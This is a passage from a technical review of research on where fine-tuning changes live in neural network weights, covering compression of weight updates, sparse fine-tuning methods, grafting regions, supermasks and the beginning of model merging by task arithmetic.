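### Newer models are harder to compress

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, tested these methods on models with much more fine-tuning behind them, including Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The average change per entry in such models was 0.002–0.004, compared with mostly less than 0.0008 in the models of earlier compression studies. Over twelve tests on five models, the methods lost much of what fine-tuning had added:

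| Method | Size relative to the full update | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 1/8 | 86% |
| Keeping the most-moved entries | 1/8 | 53% |
| Low rank (SVD) | 1/8 | 36% |
| Low rank (SVD) | 1/16 | 59% |
| One bit | 1/16 | 56% |
| One bit, then low rank for the remaining error | 1/8 | 6% |

Li and colleagues describe the first method only as random pruning. It may have lacked DARE's multiplier, so its 86% is not a reliable test of DARE. The other rows still show that the near-lossless results of 2024 don't carry over to these models. The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, and its result suggests that the information can still be compressed when the two approximations correct each other.

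They also isolated one cause by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000, 300,000, 5 million and 14 million mathematics examples. With more examples, the average weight change grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the existing compression methods did worse. Some of the redundancy in earlier models may therefore come more from light fine-tuning than from anything special about language models. Compressing normalization layers did far more damage per parameter than compressing other parts, which is consistent with learned masks selecting LayerNorm parameters unusually often.

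Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, gives a formula for DARE's damage to a whole model. It uses a ratio, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$, that compares how much the update changes the model's output probabilities with how much it would change them if every entry had a random sign. The extra change caused by DARE, relative to the change caused by the full update, is about

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}$$

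This is the whole-model version of the squared relative error. For the neuron with 4,096 equal contributions, the corresponding ratio would be 4,096. Shiromani measured it on published updates, mostly from Olmo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B. The last three columns below apply the formula to those averages:

| Training stage | $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ | Damage, 90% dropped | Damage, 99% dropped | Damage, 99.99% dropped |
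|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 2.8 | 31 | 3,100 |
| RL from the base model | 616 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 16 |
| DPO | 1,702 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 5.9 |

A damage of 1 means that the noise changes the outputs as much as the update does. The formula was accurate to within about a factor of two wherever DARE worked, so values above 1 are useful only as predictions of failure. They predict that random dropping at 0.01% fails for all three kinds of training.

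The prediction for supervised fine-tuning seems to contradict the Wizard results, where dropping 90% of the update was usually harmless. But the fine-tuning stages that Shiromani measured moved the weights a long way, by about 15% of their total length. In smaller controlled runs, the further supervised fine-tuning moved a model, the closer the update's effect came to that of a random change of the same size. This would also explain why Li and colleagues' heavily trained models are hard to compress.

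An earlier experiment appears to give the opposite ranking of training methods. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, randomly dropped half the entries in each update. The average score on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9 for the RL model but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for the supervised one. They conclude that RL updates contain less redundancy. However, they didn't rescale the remaining entries, so the drop also halved the average update. The RL model's score may have fallen because its update was weaker. Repeating the test with the remaining entries doubled would separate the two explanations.

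### Many subsets can do the same work

Two independent random draws that each keep 10% of an update have an expected Jaccard overlap of only about 5%. If each keeps 1%, the expected overlap is 0.5%. If a model works after almost any such draw, many nearly separate subsets of its update can do the same job. If the update were split at random into tenths, each tenth should then work alone after rescaling, so no single tenth would be necessary.

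The entries in these subsets need a multiplier to work, so the subsets are not sufficient regions in the grafting sense. They also don't rule out a much smaller set of parameters that works without one. On SST-2, a learned graft of 0.01% of RoBERTa's parameters scored 92.4%, while DARE with 1% scored 51.8%, about the same as guessing. The two models were fine-tuned differently, so the gap isn't purely due to the choice of parameters, but a random sample a hundred times larger clearly didn't match a good mask.

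## Training only a small subset of parameters

Keeping a random 1% of a finished weight update breaks many models. Training a random 1% of the parameters from the start works much better, because those parameters can adapt to a network that otherwise stays as it was. This is sparse fine-tuning. It chooses a subset of parameters, freezes the others at their pretrained values, and trains the subset on the task:

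$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \delta\big)$$

The mask $\gamma$ marks the trainable parameters, and $\delta$ is the change training makes to them. A graft has the same form, but it copies $\delta$ from a run in which every parameter was trainable. Researchers developed sparse fine-tuning mainly to save storage, since they can then store only the changed values and their positions for each task instead of a full copy of the model.

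### Four ways to choose the parameters

The simplest choice is to train only the biases, plus the new output layer that each task needs. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) did this with BERT and RoBERTa-base. Biases make up 0.09% of BERT-base's parameters, and training them gave an average GLUE score of 82.4, against 82.3 for full fine-tuning. BitFit compared better with full fine-tuning on small datasets than on large ones. It scored 72.3 against 70.5 on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but 84.0 against 87.1 on QQP, which has 364,000.

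Some biases are useless for this. The key biases in attention did not move at all, and the attention formula explains why. A token with query $q$ scores token $j$ by

$$q \cdot (k_j + b) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot b$$

The key bias $b$ adds the same amount to a query's attention score for every key $j$. Attention weights depend only on the differences between these scores, so the bias has no effect and its gradient is always zero. The query biases and the biases of the first feed-forward layer changed most. Training only these two kinds of bias, which make up 0.04% of the model's parameters, still gave a score of 81.1.

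Another approach uses the task's data to choose. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, ranked parameters by Fisher information, estimated on $N$ training examples:

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x_n)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The method, called FISH mask, trains the parameters with the highest Fisher values. It computes these values before training, when the new output layer is still random, and 32 examples were enough for a good mask. The running average of squared gradients that AdamW already keeps may work as well and takes less computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports nearly identical results on BERT-large when this average replaces the Fisher values. But that test was a graft that kept a very large share of the fine-tuned weights, resetting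 only half to their pretrained values.

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, learned the mask and the weight changes together. Each change is a product $z_i w_i$ of a mask entry and an ordinary trainable number. To get $z_i$, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \alpha_i\Big), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 3s - 1.5)\big)$$

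The clipping makes $z_i$ exactly 0 when $s$ is below 0.5 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 5/6. With $\alpha_i = 0$, an entry is 0 half of the time, 1 a sixth of the time, and a fraction otherwise. The probability that an entry isn't 0 is $\sigma(\alpha_i)$, so the expected number of changed parameters is the sum of these sigmoids, which training uses as an L0 penalty. With these settings, this penalty has the same form as He and colleagues' penalty on grafting masks, but here entries can reach exactly 0 during training, so rounding does less damage.

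After three epochs, Guo and colleagues keep the 0.5% largest changes and train those for a few more epochs. Their best version also gives each matrix and bias vector a shared mask entry, so training can drop a whole block at once. This version and full fine-tuning of BERT-large both averaged 80.6, while the version without shared entries averaged 79.4. Fully fine-tuning the model first, then keeping and further training only the 0.5% of parameters that moved most, averaged 75.5.

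Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also start from the most-moved parameters, but they discard the values from the first run:

1. Fine-tune the whole model and rank the parameters by how far they moved.
2. Reset every parameter to its pretrained value.
3. Train again, updating only the top $K$.

The procedure adapts the lottery ticket method but does not zero the unselected weights. Ansell and colleagues learned one sparse update for a language and another for a task, then added both to a multilingual model. Across 35 languages, this approach consistently beat the leading adapter method of the time. Their language updates for multilingual BERT changed 4.3% of the parameters, far more than the other methods described here. They also had to freeze the output embedding matrix, because otherwise most of the selected parameters came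 from it and the results were worse.

Sung and colleagues ran three of the four methods themselves on BERT-large:

| Method | Share trained | QNLI | CoLA | RTE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 93.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| FISH mask | 0.5% | 93.1 | 61.6 | 71.2 | 82.6 |
| Diff pruning | 0.5% | 91.9 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
| FISH mask | 0.08% | 93.3 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 81.3 |
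| BitFit | 0.08% | 90.4 | 60.3 | 69.6 | 81.2 |
| Random subset | 0.5% | 89.8 | 43.2 | 61.3 | 76.8 |

Training parameter subsets chosen in three very different ways came within 1.3 points of full fine-tuning. These scores therefore don't show that any one subset is the only place the skill is stored. The random subset did clearly worse, though, so the choice of parameters seems to matter.

### Retraining a grafting region

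A grafting region can serve as the trainable subset too. Panigrahi and colleagues learned a region of 0.01% of RoBERTa-base's parameters in the usual way, returned to the pretrained model, and trained only that region on the same task. The last two rows of the table give accuracy on other datasets without further training:

| | Fully fine-tuned | Graft | Region retrained | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
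| SST-2 accuracy | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| QNLI accuracy | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| QQP F1 score | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| QNLI calibration error | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| QNLI to MNLI | 65.7 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 60.5 |
| QNLI to SNLI | 62.1 | 80.1 | 66.4 | 57.4 |

Retraining recovered most of the accuracy the graft had lost on QNLI, so training these parameters directly can produce a better QNLI classifier than copying their values. But the graft's 18-point advantage on SNLI shrank to about 4 points. The retrained models' SNLI scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, but the drop is almost twice that, and accuracy on MNLI also fell.

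Panigrahi and colleagues found that a retrained region's training and test performance differed by at most about 1%, so memorizing training examples doesn't explain the drop. The region probably learned patterns that hold throughout QNLI, including its test set, but not in SNLI. One possible reason is that retraining moved these parameters further from their pretrained values than ordinary fine-tuning did, since no other parameters could change to fit the task. This could be tested by interpolating the retrained region towards the pretrained model until its changes are as small as the graft's, then checking whether it transfers as well.

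The same 8,500 positions can therefore hold two classifiers that score within 3 points of each other on QNLI but almost 14 points apart on SNLI. What the model has learned depends on the values of the changes as well as their positions, which the mask identifies.

### Where a skill can be learned and where fine-tuning put it

Training only the biases of RoBERTa matches full fine-tuning on QNLI almost exactly. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and grafted only the biases, the graft did not recover the skill.

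A model with two parameters shows how both results can be true. Suppose its output is $10u + v$, both parameters start at 0, and the task needs an output of 1. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, so $u$ moves ten times as far as $v$, and each unit of that movement also counts for ten times as much:

| | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
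| Both trained | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Graft of $v$ only | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Only $v$ trained | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grafting $v$ recovers 1% of the improvement, which shows that ordinary fine-tuning put the change almost entirely in $u$. Training $v$ alone recovers the full improvement, so the change could go in $v$ if $u$ were unavailable. Biases in a real network probably behave like $v$. Training them alone can be enough to learn the task, but in ordinary fine-tuning most of the improvement comes from changes to the millions of weights around them.

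Good performance after sparse training shows that training a small subset of parameters can be enough to learn a skill, but it can't show that a fully fine-tuned model uses the same parameters. The same limit applies to the subnetworks that Mukherjee and colleagues retrained after reinforcement learning.

The example also shows why sparse training needs a large learning rate. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01, training both parameters gets within 1% of the target in one step, while training $v$ alone leaves 37% of the error after 100 steps. At a rate of 1, training $v$ alone reaches the target in one step, but training both parameters diverges.

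### Random subsets with a high learning rate

Random subsets looked poor in early experiments. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained a random subset of BERT-base's parameters, equal in number to the biases that BitFit trains. The random subset scored 78.5 on average, compared with 82.4 for the biases. In Sung and colleagues' experiments, a random subset scored 5.8 points lower than the FISH mask.

Training random subsets of parameters still worked far better than random grafts, which left RoBERTa-base at chance on QNLI. BERT-base reached 87.8% on the same task when only a random 0.09% of its parameters were trained, compared with 90.7% for full fine-tuning and 68.7% with the network frozen. The difference between the models can't account for so large a gap.

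The comparisons may also have been unfair to random subsets by using learning rates that were too low for them. Most randomly chosen parameters resemble $v$ and need much larger steps than parameters with high Fisher information, which resemble $u$ because a small movement has a large effect. Sung and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 0.0001, twice the rate that worked best for most tasks. Ben-Zaken and colleagues don't give separate rates for their random runs.

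Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, searched much higher rates. They trained random subsets of the query and value matrices in three OPT language models, using 1,000 examples from each of eleven datasets. The table gives the average scores, with shares as a percentage of the whole model:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random, 0.1% | Random, 0.01% | Random, 0.001% |
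|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

Training a random 0.1% of the parameters matches full fine-tuning in every model, and training 0.01% also matches it in the largest. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models can tolerate sparser masks. The number of trainable parameters seems to explain this better than the percentage does. Training about 130,000 parameters, which is 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, reaches at least 99% of the full fine-tuning score in each. With about 13,000 parameters, the two smaller models reach 97% and 95%.

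Training a small random subset of parameters works best at much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B with 0.001% of the parameters trainable, the best rate was 0.05, which is 5,000 to 50,000 times the best rate for full fine-tuning on the same tasks. The random subset scored 95.5% on SST-2, against 94.7% for full fine-tuning, and 83.0% on RTE, against 85.9%. When Xu and Zhang trained the image model CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best rate rose tenfold each time the trainable share fell tenfold, from 0.001 at 1% to 0.1 at 0.01%. With a tenth as many parameters, each has to move about ten times as far to produce the same change in the output.

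Xu and Zhang explain the stability of such large steps by curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss stays stable if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. In the two-parameter example, this curvature is 101 when both parameters can move and 1 when only $v$ can. Xu and Zhang prove that in linear regression with many more parameters than examples, random masking shrinks the curvature roughly in proportion to the trainable share. They also measured lower curvature in the masked language models, and found that training ended further from the pretrained weights even though fewer of them could move.

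Very small random subsets can fall behind full fine-tuning when there is more training data. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, training a random 0.01% of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model slightly beat full fine-tuning when both used 1,000 examples. With all 27,300 examples, it scored 74.5%, compared with 81.2% for full fine-tuning, although a random 0.1% still reached 80.1%. BitFit shows the same pattern, which suggests that small subsets lack the capacity they need when there is more to learn. The OPT subsets were also drawn from only part of the network, including the value matrices, which grafting masks often select.

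The arrangement of the trained parameters may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Xu and Zhang found that training whole columns of a matrix worked worse than training scattered entries. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that training whole rows and columns worked slightly better, with an average score of 79.5 against 78.5 for scattered entries.

In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) randomly divided a vision model's weights into eight equal, non-overlapping parts and trained each part on a different image-classification task. Accuracy averaged 89.8%, compared with 92.8% for full fine-tuning, although a learning rate better suited to training an eighth of the weights might narrow this gap. A different random division would have put each task's changes in different weights, presumably with similar accuracy.

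### How many free directions a task needs

Many different subsets can work because a task usually imposes far fewer constraints than there are parameters. In the two-parameter example, the task imposes a single equation, $10u + v = 1$. Its solutions form a line that crosses both axes, so training either parameter alone can solve the task.

A task's intrinsic dimension is the number of free directions that training needs to solve it, which is one in this example. To measure it in a real network, researchers train a short list of numbers $z$ and use a fixed random matrix $P$ to spread their effect over all the parameters:

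$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + Pz$$

The goal is to find the shortest list of numbers, $z$, that lets the model perform well enough. According to Xu and Zhang, Aghajanyan and colleagues defined "well enough" in 2020 as 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Training a random subset of the parameters is the special case in which each number in $z$ changes one parameter.

Easy tasks like SST-2 need little improvement to reach that threshold, since a prompted model can start at 88% of its final accuracy, so training very few directions would be enough.

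Low intrinsic dimension explains why a small region can be enough even if that region isn't special. If a few thousand directions can solve QNLI, many sets of a few thousand parameters should also solve it after training. The size of a grafting region is only an upper limit on the number of directions needed for its level of accuracy, since retraining the same parameters could do at least as well and a smaller set might too. Panigrahi and colleagues' regions grew more slowly than the training data, but the MultiRC results suggest that the number of directions needed can still rise with more data, at least when the goal is to match full fine-tuning.

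How well sparse training works also depends on whether the network was pretrained. Sung and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10. With a fixed FISH mask covering 0.5% of the parameters, the share that matched full fine-tuning on BERT-large, it reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% when all the parameters were trained. Choosing a new mask every epoch raised accuracy to 90.5%, but this let training change many more parameters in total.

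## Does the mask find the skill or help create it?

A mask search is a kind of training, because it runs gradient descent on the same loss and labeled examples as fine-tuning, but it changes mask entries instead of weights. When a graft gives correct answers on QNLI, fine-tuning may have put the skill into those 8,500 weights, where the search then found it. But the search may instead have picked, from the many numbers in the weight update, a combination that happens to solve the task.

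### How much a mask can store

The number of possible masks limits how much information the choice of a mask can carry. Picking 8,500 parameters out of 85 million takes

$$\log_2\binom{85{,}000{,}000}{8{,}500} \approx 8{,}500\left(\log_2\frac{85{,}000{,}000}{8{,}500} + \log_2 e\right) \approx 125{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

Panigrahi and colleagues trained their QNLI masks on 4,096 examples from each of two classes. At one bit per label, the labels contain 8,192 bits, and the mask could store 15 times that much. A mask of only 430 parameters would take as many bits to specify as the labels contain. The gap is larger for the 1% masks of He and colleagues, which each take about 7 million bits to specify but were trained on only 128 labels for a two-class task.

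Although the mask has a large capacity, there is good evidence that the search didn't use it to memorize labels. A mask that stored the labels of individual examples would do much better on those examples than on new ones, but the grafts' training and test performance differed by only about 1%. On QNLI, the graft therefore gets more than 1,000 of its 8,192 training examples wrong. The small gap doesn't rule out that the search learned a general rule from the labels, because such a rule would also work on new examples.

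### Supermasks

Selecting which weights to keep can improve a network's performance without changing their values. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) introduced the term "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance by setting some of its random weights to zero. The paper's best simple rule kept the weights that became large, without changing sign, when the same network was trained. This mask gave the untrained network 80% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset.

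That rule uses information from a training run, but later searches learned the mask directly. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes one method that learned a probability of keeping each random weight and reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper then reports the first supermask to match a trained dense network. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that a subnetwork of a random ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

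Sums of random numbers show why this is possible. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, whose sums mostly lie between −5 and 5. The sums are about 0.00001 apart on average, so some subset comes very close to almost any moderate target. A wide random network similarly contains many combinations of weights that could replace one trained weight.

*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a single random network for thousands of tasks, with a separate mask for each. The weights are the same for every task, so everything specific to a task must be in its mask. If grafting masks worked like this, finding a region would show almost nothing about what fine-tuning did.

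However, grafting masks are much sparser, keeping only 0.01% of weights. *Signing the Supermask* (2022) reports unusually small subnetworks that keep 0.5–4% of the original weights, and its masks can also flip a weight's sign, which grafting masks can't. But a grafting mask has less to create, because the pretrained network already processes language and only needs a correction.

### Evidence from the grafts themselves

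The mask search uses the labels about as often as fine-tuning does. It takes only 100 steps, but each step uses 1,024 examples, so it processes about 102,000 in total. For a two-class task with 4,096 examples per class, fine-tuning took 16,384 steps with 2, 4 or 8 examples each, or 33,000–131,000 in total. The small number of search steps has been used to defend grafting, but it is weak evidence that the search learns little from the labels.

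The graft also shares many of the fine-tuned model's errors. Both models misclassify the same 8% or so of QNLI examples, whereas independent errors would coincide on fewer than 2%. But classifiers trained separately on the same task also tend to fail on the same difficult examples. It would be more useful to compare this overlap with that of a separately trained model of similar accuracy, such as the one Panigrahi and colleagues produced by training only the biases.

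Random masks fail, which shows that the choice of parameters matters. But we would expect that whether the search finds a skill or creates one, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

Masks chosen without labels are more informative. The Fisher ranking, as Sung and colleagues defined it, averages over the model's own predicted labels, so it needs the task's texts but not the correct answers. If Panigrahi and colleagues calculated it this way, any improvement from a Fisher graft must come from the fine-tuned values. The table converts their scores to recovered gain, using the 0.01% random graft as the baseline:

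| Recovered gain | Learned mask, 0.01% | Fisher mask, 0.01% | Fisher mask, 0.1% | Fisher mask, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 101% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| AG News | 94% | 54% | 62% | 22% |
| QNLI | 91% | 39% | 82% | 76% |
| QQP | 88% | 19% | 79% | 87% |

On SST-2, 8,500 weights chosen without labels recover nearly all of the improvement, so the mask search can have added little. On QNLI and QQP, Fisher masks need ten times as many parameters to recover about 80%. Sparse parts of the update clearly contain much of these skills too, although the QNLI scores vary a lot between runs. It is unclear why learned masks do so much better at 0.01%. The search may identify the useful weights more accurately, or it may create part of the skill itself.

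The search's failure on single-task AdamW models also suggests that it can't build a classifier from just any update. But AdamW's individual weight changes may have been too small for any combination of 8,500 of them to have much effect.

Another clue is how little data a mask can need. He et al. learned masks for the image model CLIP from 64 labeled examples per class. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, that is 640 images. The graft scored 96.3% and the fine-tuned model 97.5%. It seems unlikely that 640 images alone could teach CLIP to do this well, so most of the skill probably came from the weight update. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same 640 images would test this directly.

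The GPT2-XL graft also supports this, since it matched the fine-tuned model on ARC's science questions even though the mask search used none of them. But this is weak evidence if GPT2-XL scored about as well before fine-tuning, because then a graft that changed nothing would also match.

### Masks over noise and reset networks

A learned mask over random noise can sometimes replace a learned weight update. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model and send their weight changes to a server. In *Masked Random Noise for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) instead had each device generate random noise, learn a mask over it, and send only the mask and the random seed needed to regenerate the noise. The server added the masked noise to the shared model as if it were an ordinary weight update.

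On CIFAR-10, with the data divided randomly among the devices, this method reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for ordinary federated training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 55.4%, compared with 56.1%. The size of the noise mattered much more than the shape of its distribution. The method matched ordinary training on CIFAR-10 when the upper limit of the noise was between 0.0025 and 0.01, which suggests that any comparison with a real weight update should use noise of a similar size.

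The experiment shows that useful changes can come from masking noise that contains no information about the task. But the search had far more freedom than a grafting search, which has to find one very sparse mask over one fixed update. Li and colleagues set no limit on how many entries a mask could keep, and ten devices generated new noise in each of 200 rounds, so the final CIFAR-10 model combines 2,000 masks.

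A different control keeps the mask search and removes what the network learned in pretraining. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, learned masks that switched off neurons in BERT, together with a new output layer for each task. They then repeated the search after resetting the model's layers to random values, with and without its pretrained word embeddings:

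| Score (%) | Mask, pretrained BERT | Mask, layers reset | Mask, everything reset | Fine-tuning, layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Parsing grammatical structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 79.1 |
| Recognizing names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 81.8 |

For parsing, the mask search depended heavily on BERT's pretraining. On the reset layers, it did much worse than fine-tuning, even though a mask over BERT's neurons has about 55,000 bits, several times the number of labels in a two-class grafting task. For parts of speech, the reset model came within 6 points of the pretrained one. Much of the reset model's score probably comes from the embeddings and the trained output layer, since many words are nearly always the same part of speech.

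In pretrained BERT, the weights kept by the masks were concentrated in progressively higher layers for part-of-speech tagging, parsing and name recognition. In the reset model, they were spread evenly across the layers. This suggests that a mask's location can depend on the network and not just the search. The same comparison could test whether grafting regions are concentrated in the middle layers because of the skill or because the search tends to choose those layers.

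Cao and colleagues also limited the information in the mask by making many weights share a single entry. The masked model still did well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing when the mask had only 72 bits, one for each large weight matrix. A mask that small can't store many labels, though the trained output layer can still learn from them. A graft could use the same safeguard by selecting blocks of weights, though the region would be much larger.

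### A mask over a shuffled update

The most direct control would shuffle the entries of the weight update within each matrix and change nothing else. This keeps the sizes of the changes but assigns them to random weights. The mask search, with the same labels and limit of 8,500 parameters, would then have to build a classifier from changes unrelated to the weights they modify.

The toy sentiment classifier shows how this could succeed. Suppose shuffling moves the change of 1.0 from "never" to "somehow", and the search selects only that change. The table compares this with the graft of "never" from the real update. Review C is "Somehow fun turned dull", which is negative:

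| | Score of A (positive) | Score of B (negative) | Score of C (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real update, "never" grafted | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Shuffled update, "somehow" grafted | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

Both grafts classify reviews A and B correctly, so a search using only those two would not favor the real update. The shuffled graft fails on review C. With more training reviews, the search would probably reject "somehow", but a network with 85 million entries might contain another combination that also works on new reviews.

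Panigrahi and colleagues don't report results for the shuffled graft. On QNLI, the random graft scores 50.7% and the learned graft scores 84.7%. A shuffled graft score near 50.7% would mean that the search works only with the real update, while a score near 84.7% would mean that the search can produce the classifier by itself. If the shuffled graft scored 60%, selection alone could account for about a quarter of the learned graft's advantage over the random graft.

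There is some reason to expect a low score with SGD, because SGD tends to make its largest changes to weights that the loss is sensitive to. Shuffling moves most of those changes to weights that affect the loss much less.

A second control would search a real update from an unrelated task, such as looking for a QNLI region in the AG News update. Unlike shuffling, this preserves the patterns that fine-tuning produces within matrices. But some of what a model learns on one task can be useful on another, so success would be harder to interpret.

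### Would another search find the same region?

Even if a region contains a skill that fine-tuning put there, many other regions may contain it too. Panigrahi and colleagues only assert that regions learned from different samples overlap heavily, and their bound on overfitting barely depends on that overlap. Allowing every possible region of 8,500 parameters would loosen the bound by only about 20%, so it would be almost as tight if the regions had nothing in common.

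The best available numbers come from comparing two methods of choosing a region. At 1% of the parameters, the learned and Fisher regions for QQP scored 78.7% and 75.9%, with a Jaccard overlap of 2.3%. For SST-2, they scored 92.3% and 91.6%, with an overlap of 1.9%. In each case, the two regions share less than 5% of their parameters.

That makes a unique 1% region very unlikely, but the regions could still share a smaller set of parameters that accounts for most of the performance gain. On QQP, they share about 38,000 parameters, more than four times as many as a 0.01% graft contains. Removing the shared parameters from both regions and grafting the rest would show whether the regions are really alternatives.

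Indirect evidence also suggests that the samples affect which parameters are chosen. For 0.01% regions on QQP, the overlap between learned and Fisher regions averaged 11.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The overlap wouldn't vary if both methods chose the same parameters every time, but the variation doesn't show which method's choices changed, or by how much.

A direct measurement would need to separate variation in the search from variation in the fine-tuning. Repeating the search on one fine-tuned model with different examples would test the search, while repeating the fine-tuning as well would test whether the skill ends up in the same place each time. The starting mask also needs to vary, because two regions found from the same 850 starting parameters would have a Jaccard overlap of about 5% even if they shared no other parameters.

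Research on pruning gives a reason to expect differences between runs. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks in BERT that survived pruning for a task under every random seed. These components formed much smaller subnetworks than those from individual runs, and most of the individual runs kept over half the model. The study removed whole components instead of selecting weight changes, so its figures don't apply to grafts.

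Successfully training a random subset of weights, as *SliceFine* (2025) did with 10% of the weights in each RoBERTa matrix, doesn't show whether a mask finds a skill or helps create it, because training gives those weights new values.

### Returning the region to its pretrained values

Panigrahi and colleagues didn't return a region to its pretrained values in the fine-tuned model, or look for a second region outside the first.

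In the calibration results for QNLI, the graft's average confidence is about 85%, well below the fine-tuned model's estimated 98%, so the updates to the other 99.99% of the parameters must change the model's outputs considerably. Those updates might only make the model more confident in answers that the grafted region already determines, or they might be enough to solve the task alone.

Evidence from other kinds of regions suggests redundancy. Liao and colleagues found attention matrices that recovered most of CLIP's gain on charts, but they could revert these matrices without lowering accuracy. Random dropping also suggests that many separate parts of an update can have the same effect after rescaling. But neither experiment removed a learned 0.01% region, whose parameters the search chose for their unusually large effect.

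A reversion test would need a control. Returning 8,500 sensitive weights to their old values could disrupt a fine-tuned model simply because the other weights had adjusted to the new ones. Reverting the same number of other sensitive weights, such as those with high Fisher information, would show how much damage to expect in general. It would also help to check whether the reverted model still performs well on other tasks.

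Finding a second region would be better evidence of redundancy than a reversion that did no harm, because it would show that other changes can produce the skill from the pretrained model. Researchers could rerun the search with the first region excluded, then with both excluded. The number of separate regions that reach the same accuracy would measure how concentrated the skill is.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery* did something similar for pruning. It built "bad" subnetworks mainly from the parts that pruning had discarded, and compared them with the "good" subnetworks and with random ones of the same size. The good subnetworks usually contained more than half of the model, so there were too few discarded parts, and the bad subnetworks had to include some of the good parts. A 0.01% graft avoids this problem because it leaves almost the entire update for a second search.

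### Locating a fact and editing it

Related research on facts in language models uses causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a prompt and then restores individual internal activations to see which bring back the correct answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where restoration worked best did not predict where editing the fact worked best. Citing this finding, He and colleagues describe the relationship between localized regions and successful editing as unclear.

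The result doesn't apply directly to grafting, because causal tracing locates activations and grafting locates weight changes. But the biases in RoBERTa show a similar mismatch, since training them alone teaches the model QNLI, while grafting them doesn't recover the skill. Someone could therefore change the model's behaviour on QNLI through the biases, even though a search for the skill would have located it elsewhere.

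## Merging models by keeping only each task's region

A region that recovers a task is useful for merging models, even if other regions would work too. Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model into a single model that handles all their tasks, using arithmetic on the weights instead of training again on all the data. The simplest methods combine whole weight updates, so changes that one task doesn't need can interfere with another task. Combining only each task's region should reduce this interference.

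### Adding whole weight updates

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) proposes adding the updates together. With $\tau_i$ for the weight update of task $i$ and $n$ tasks in total, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ is the same for every task. If $\lambda = 1/n$, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. A larger value strengthens every task's changes, including the unwanted ones, so people usually try values from 0.1 to 1 and keep whichever scores best on held-out examples.

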